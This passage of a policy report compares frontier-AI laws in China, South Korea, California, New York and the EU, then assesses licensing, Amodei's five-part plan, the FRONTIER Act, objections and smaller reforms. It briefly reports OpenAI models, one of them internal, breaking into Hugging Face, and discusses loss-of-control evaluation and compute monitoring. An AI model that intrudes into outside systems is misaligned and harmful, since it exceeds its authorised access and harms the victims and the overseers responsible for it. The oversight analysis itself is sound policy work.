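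Congress could override state AI laws such as SB 53, but it has not done so, and SB 53 looks safer than it did a year ago. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill (Broadband Breakfast, *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook*, 2026). The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reporting. One of its two sponsors, the Democrat Lori Trahan, is now rewriting it so that stricter state laws would survive. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her Republican co-sponsor has not agreed to the changes, but that Democrats will control both chambers from January.

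### The laws side by side

The last row gives the EU's AI Act for comparison.

| Law and status in December 2026 | Trigger | What the developer provides before release | Can officials inspect or test? | Can they delay or forbid release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures; in force since August 2023 | Offering the mainland public a service that could shape opinion or mobilise people | Security self-assessment, labelling rules, blocked keywords, test questions | Yes, mainly for prohibited content | Yes, by withholding approval |
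| South Korea's AI Basic Act; in force, with enforcement largely paused | Offering a model above 10^26 operations that meets further conditions | Results of risk management, with no deadline tied to release | Yes, if they suspect a breach | No approval needed, but they can order a company to stop a breach |
| California's SB 53; in force since January 2026 | Training, or starting to train, a model above 10^26 operations | From large developers, a public framework and confidential summaries of risk from internal use | Not under SB 53; the attorney general can issue subpoenas | Not under SB 53; a court could restrict testing under general law |
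| New York's RAISE Act; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Much as in California | Much as in California, plus a disclosure statement every two years | No right to test; the new office may add reporting duties | No |
| EU AI Act; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Placing a model on the EU market; earlier coverage is disputed | Notice within two weeks of knowing that a model will pass 10^25 operations | Yes, under conditions, if the Act covers the model | No approval needed; the Commission claims an interim power that nobody has tested in court |

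## What would give regulators access before release, and what are the objections?

None of the AI laws described so far requires a developer to prove to officials what its model can do before releasing it. Under medicines law, by contrast, a drug company must show that its product is safe and works before selling it, so the regulator doesn't have to look for evidence.

### What carries over from medicines

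Observer's *Dario Amodei Wants to Pace A.I* (2026), an opinion article, argues that AI companies should be free to experiment in the laboratory, but that their models should pass a thorough evaluation before wide release.

The burden of proof used in medicines regulation would work well for AI, because a developer would lose sales every day until it gave the regulator its test results. Under the AI Act, a developer whose model is below the compute threshold loses nothing by keeping those results to itself.

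The timetable for approving medicines would suit AI models poorly. The EU allows 210 days to review a medicine. A review of that length starting on 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, would have ended on 3 November, after the company had released Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1. Medicines regulators can take this long because an approved drug keeps the same composition, and the company needs their agreement to change it significantly. An AI developer may change its model every week, so a regulator would have to approve a range of versions and ask for a new application when tests showed a jump in capability.

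Users also discover some capabilities only after release, when they find better prompts or connect the model to new tools. Medicines regulators have a similar problem with rare side effects, so they monitor drugs on sale and withdraw some of them. A regulator could do the same with a model that runs on its developer's servers, but nobody can recall weights that thousands of people have downloaded.

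The biggest difference between drugs and AI models is that a model used only inside the company can endanger outsiders far more than a compound in a locked laboratory can. One of the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face was for internal research only, so a check at release would have come too late. An earlier step in drug regulation fits AI better. In the United States, a company must send the regulator its plans and laboratory results, and normally wait 30 days, before giving a new drug to its first volunteers. An AI developer could similarly have to send the regulator its test results before its staff start relying on a new model for real work.

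Licensing wouldn't remove the need to classify models. Every new medicine needs approval, but few people want to license every small chatbot, so the regulator would still have to know which models were capable enough to need a licence.

### Licensing in stages

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024, posted online in July 2025), Belfield describes how a licensing system could grow out of existing rules. Developers would first have to notify the government of any planned training run above about 10^26 operations. Later, they might have to submit a "safety case", as operators of nuclear power plants do, giving a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually the regulator could refuse permission to start, as regulators can with rocket launches and some biological experiments.

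A second check would take place at release. Independent evaluators would test the model, perhaps with access to its weights, and the regulator would decide whether to authorise deployment. If the results were unsatisfactory, the regulator could require more tests, stronger safeguards or further training.

In Belfield's scheme, a developer wouldn't have to give notice of a run below the threshold, but evaluators would still test the resulting model before release, so they could catch a distilled model that matched the frontier with little compute. They would have many more models to test, however, because the threshold is what limits the scheme to a handful of companies.

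Belfield would enforce all this by preventing companies that refuse oversight from accumulating enough chips for a frontier training run. This depends on progress continuing to require ever larger runs, and Belfield concedes that better algorithms would weaken the case. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's recent acceleration suggests the weakness is serious.

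### Hungary's Frontier AI Safety Team

In an informal discussion paper published in October 2026, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. According to the Hungarian news site 444, the experts could join while a developer was still building and testing a model, assess its risks and, if necessary, slow or stop its development. The Romanian site Calea Europeană, citing Politico, reports that Hungary wants pre-vetted evaluators with security clearance, and a network of national contact points for cases where a provider loses control of a model. Newsbomb's *Politico για Anthropic* reports that developers would have to accept the evaluators.

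The main weakness of the AI Office's requests for information is that the office has to know in advance which documents to ask for. Experts inside a laboratory wouldn't have this problem.

The EU would have to change its law to let the experts halt a training run, because the AI Act has no provision for this. Even then, the experts would probably have to recommend a halt and leave the order to the Commission, because the Court of Justice limits the delegation of powers.

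Zoltán Tanács, Hungary's science and technology minister, promoted the idea at a meeting of EU ministers on 1 December and argued that companies' voluntary pledges were not enough. Finland and Estonia have asked for something more modest, an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models.

### Amodei's plan

Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for mandatory testing in June 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 30 November he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), which outlines a law with five elements but rejects a pause in AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable".

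According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, the law would apply only to frontier companies, which would have to assess risks whenever they started training a new frontier model, started using one internally or released one. Government agencies or licensed private testers would examine models for dangerous biological and cyber capabilities, loss of control and threats to national security. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable. Every frontier company would also have to give evaluators access similar to an employee's.

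The fourth element is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to help build the next generation, except for safety work. A qualified agency could extend the wait. Under the fifth element, an agency such as CAISI would set capability thresholds, and regulators could block a model that crossed one without a matching improvement in safety. Amodei doesn't propose any values for these thresholds, so the agency, like the Commission, would lack an agreed measure of capability.

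The waiting period wouldn't delay a model's release, but it would give a regulator time to learn about the model before that model shaped its successor. If a regulator sent its questions on the first day of a 60-day wait, and the answers took as long as OpenAI's and Anthropic's did in the autumn, the regulator would have two weeks left. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic is now testing a 14-day wait on itself. Answers that took as long would arrive a month after that wait ended.

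The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports independent audits of risk assessments but suspects that an unwilling company could game any rules lawmakers wrote. He notes that Anthropic has one safety framework for complying with California's law and another that it treats as its real policy. Others think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control.

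### The FRONTIER Act

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) is the most detailed of these proposals. Its sponsors introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925, and the House referred it to two committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). As introduced, it has three tiers of developer, and each has the duties of the tiers above it in this table:

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
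|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or started training, a model above 10^26 operations | Report on each model by the time of release; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Registration, a public safety framework, a yearly audit, and summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months |
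| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | Ongoing assessment by a licensed private verifier, with a report at least every six months |

A very large developer would have to give its verifier "timely access upon request" to unredacted records, staff and systems, including those for models it uses only internally. The verifier would send its reports to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't edit them first. The department could also order an extra assessment at any time.

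The bill doesn't require approval before release, but it would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model's development, release or internal use on finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". This is roughly a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days. The developer could demand a hearing, after which the Secretary could issue a final order for 90 days and renew it. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison.

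The bill has several gaps as a way of classifying models. A large developer couldn't legally develop a frontier model without registering, but the registration form covers the company's owners, offices and contacts, not which models it is training. The penalty for not registering is $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year, which is trivial for a company that has spent a billion dollars on AI. A laboratory with almost no revenue wouldn't count as large, however much it spent, and a company that keeps its best model in-house could easily be in that position.

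The department could raise the compute threshold by regulation but not lower it, so it couldn't bring in efficient models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations as algorithms improved. An emergency order would normally extend to later models trained largely on the banned model's outputs, whatever their compute, even though the bill's provisions for finding models wouldn't cover those below the threshold.

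### The objections

#### Theft and leaks

Every outsider with access to a model is another person a thief could hack or bribe. Goyal and colleagues point out that even ordinary API access carries risks, because users can extract training data or distil the model.

Secure remote testing reduces the danger to a model's weights, and the FRONTIER Act would let a company require auditors to work on its premises and limit the notes and copies they make. The weights are at some risk even without outside access. Diario TI reports that Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems.

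#### Delay

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's science and technology council, calls pre-release approval a "DMV for AI", after the offices where Americans queue for driving licences. In August 2026, he predicted that it would make models wait in line for tests, as drugs and aircraft do for years, and that China would win as a result (quoted in Freedom Bunker, *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World*, 2026).

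He is right about a review as slow as the one for medicines. Amodei puts the American lead over China at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and a 210-day review would take up seven of them. The objection is much weaker against access without approval, because a developer can keep working while a regulator tests its model. Chinese developers also have to queue for approval, which held up Baidu's chatbot for months. And Anthropic has just postponed the start of its next training run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, so at least one leading company evidently finds some delay acceptable.

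#### Too few qualified people

Compulsory testing can't begin until there are testers to do it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) makes a related criticism of a policy blueprint from OpenAI, arguing that it presents a sequence with "unstated prerequisites" as a list of duties. The FRONTIER Act partly addresses this problem, because its assessment duty would begin only after the government had licensed a verifier with capacity to take on work. Congress's auditors would also report every year on whether there were enough verifiers.

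METR's acceleration study at Anthropic took about half a person-year, so repeating it twice a year at six companies would take six full-time staff. If each company also needed equally large studies of biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks, the total would be 24 staff, more than half the number of safety specialists at the AI Office. A government could afford this, but hiring that many people as good as METR's would be hard because developers want them too.

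EU member states have been slow to set up enforcement of even their existing AI rules. In November 2026, 15 months after the deadline, 16 of them had not finalised their choice of national authority under the AI Act, according to mitk.am's *ԵՄ երկրները դեռևս չեն կարողանում համաձայնության գալ արհեստական բանականության հարցում* (2026). Hungary, which wants to send EU experts into AI laboratories, was among the six that had not chosen one at all.

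Karnofsky (2024), in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, warns that waiting for the science to mature could take decades, and recommends starting with rough methods and revising them often. This supports early access more than early licensing, because a regulator can learn from a crude test but would struggle to defend a ban based on one in court.

#### Developers in another country

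The EU has few frontier laboratories, so Hungary's experts would mostly need to work in the United States, with the company's consent or under an agreement with the US government.

The EU can make access a condition of selling in Europe. Medicines regulators inspect foreign factories on this basis. But this gives the EU no power over a company that doesn't sell there, and the American government could still forbid a company to hand over its model. Only the home state has reliable power over a developer that uses its models only in-house.

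An international agreement could let regulators share test results instead of each demanding its own access. On 1 December, EU ministers called for a global agreement on AI safety, according to UA.News' *EU ministers call for global AI safety pact*. Such an agreement would take time to negotiate, and China suspects that American calls for a slowdown are meant to keep China behind.

#### Capture by the companies

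Sacks has called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the biggest companies would shape rules to suit themselves. In an Axios story reprinted as Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), he argues that testing and audits are fixed costs that large laboratories can afford but makers of small custom models can't.

This would be a good objection to licensing every model, but it doesn't apply to plans that exempt small companies, such as Amodei's. The FRONTIER Act's verifiers would assess only companies that had spent at least $10 billion on AI in three years, and even a $20 million assessment would be 0.2 percent of that spending. Sacks has a better point about companies just below the frontier, which would face new costs as soon as they caught up.

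Capture could also produce rules that are too weak. *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025) warns that the industry could write a federal standard that requires a few disclosures and overrides stricter state laws. It cites Washington State's facial recognition law, which Microsoft supported and which made audits optional. The original FRONTIER Act is open to this criticism because it would bar states from imposing new duties on the same subjects. Amodei now wants federal law to be a minimum that states can exceed.

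A regulator that depends on companies for its staff, tests and technical knowledge may also come to share their views, as the FAA did when it relied on Boeing. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded the video company Argil, argues that Amodei offers much on aligning AI but nothing on aligning the officials who could switch it off. The FRONTIER Act addresses part of this problem with conflict-of-interest rules for verifiers and court review of final orders. But it lets each developer choose its own verifier, and a verifier that wants to be rehired has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic's June proposals, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, deal with this better. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, they include a system for rating evaluators and assigning them to companies to prevent "evaluator shopping".

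#### Constitutional and trade-secret limits

American law treats trade secrets as property, which the government can't take without paying. In 1984 the Supreme Court applied this to safety data that Monsanto had submitted to register its pesticides. It held that a company generally can't complain of a taking if it submits data in return for permission to sell, knowing how the government may use it. A developer seeking a licence would be in a similar position, but one forced to give regulators access to a model it never meant to sell would have a stronger case, because it gets nothing in return.

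Confidential access is easier to defend than publication. Under the FRONTIER Act, verifiers' reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests, and companies could redact trade secrets from the public versions. Inspectors would usually need a warrant to enter an American company's premises without consent, but a law could provide for such warrants.

Orders to stop a model raise harder questions. A developer could argue that publishing a model's weights is speech, so requiring a licence would be censorship in advance. A panel of federal judges accepted a similar argument about encryption code in 1999, though the court later withdrew the ruling. Developers would also object that they could challenge a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act in court only on constitutional grounds until a final order replaced it.

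In the EU, companies can refuse to answer questions that would make them admit a breach, but since a 1989 judgment they have had to supply facts and documents. Training compute and test results are facts, so companies could rarely use this right to withhold them.

#### Would trust bring more information?

Some people think voluntary access works better because a company that trusts its testers will show them more than any law could list. There is good evidence for this, since Britain's institute, which cannot compel anyone, tested Mythos months before the EU's cybersecurity agency did. A developer may also share less if it expects its results to bring new duties.

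But voluntary access is least dependable when the company and the regulator disagree. Britain reportedly lost early access to Mythos 5.1 without a public explanation, and the AI Office found that the documents OpenAI and Anthropic volunteered after the summer's incidents were insufficient. Even Amodei writes that nobody should trust self-regulation by large technology companies as a complete solution. He recommended voluntary steps in September mainly because laws take time, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

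Regulators can also combine voluntary reporting with enforcement powers. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a system run by NASA and gain some protection from penalties, while the FAA keeps its full powers. The AI Office could promise not to fine a company over test results it volunteered early, but still use those results to classify the model.

### Smaller reforms

Lawmakers could fill many of the gaps without creating a licence:

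| Reform | Missing fact it would supply | What it would leave unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Notice when training starts | That the model exists, and its planned compute | What the finished model can do |
| Reports from computing providers | Whether a developer's compute figure is plausible | Which models the chips trained |
| Whistleblower protection | What staff know and the company hasn't reported | Anything staff don't know or won't risk reporting |
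| Access on request before release | What the model can do | Whether there are other models |
| Presumption that a model is in the upper class | The developer's evidence that it is weaker | Whether that evidence understates the model |

Lawmakers could tie the AI Act's notification duty to the start of training, so that it clearly covers models a developer doesn't plan to sell. They could also set the threshold for notification lower than the one for classification, because a notice places little burden on developers. If the notification threshold were 10^24 operations, the developer in the earlier example would have to report its distilled model, which used about half the compute needed for the upper class.

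Computing providers could check these notices. Reaching 10^25 operations takes about 234,000 chip-days on the Commission's assumptions about the H100 chip, so a cloud company could report any customer that used more than that within, say, six months. A developer that split its run between three providers might stay below the limit at each, so the regulator would also need to add up smaller totals. Developers that own their data centres would have to report on themselves. Belfield describes how an auditor could check them by sending cryptographic challenges to random chips. A chip that answers late may be busy with an unreported run, but the auditor doesn't learn what the chip is working on.

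Whistleblowers could reveal a training run that neither the developer nor its computing provider had reported. EU law protects people who report breaches, but an engineer may not know whether a developer's failure to disclose an in-house model is a breach. Protecting anyone who reports a model's capabilities to the AI Office in good faith would solve this for staff in Europe, but staff in California would need protection under American law.

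A duty to give access on request would help classification most, because the regulator could test a model below the compute threshold without first showing that it belonged in the upper class. To keep developers from stalling, the law could bar release until testers had had access to the model for 20 business days, after which the developer could launch without waiting for the results. The duty would work only if the regulator knew which models to ask for, so lawmakers should adopt it together with early notice.

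Lawmakers could extend the AI Act's presumption of high-impact capabilities, which now depends on compute, to every new general-purpose model, including distilled models, from a company that already has a model in the systemic-risk class. The company would then have a reason to send the Commission test results for its smaller models. The Commission would receive many applications to remove obviously weak models from the class, and would need a short deadline for granting them.
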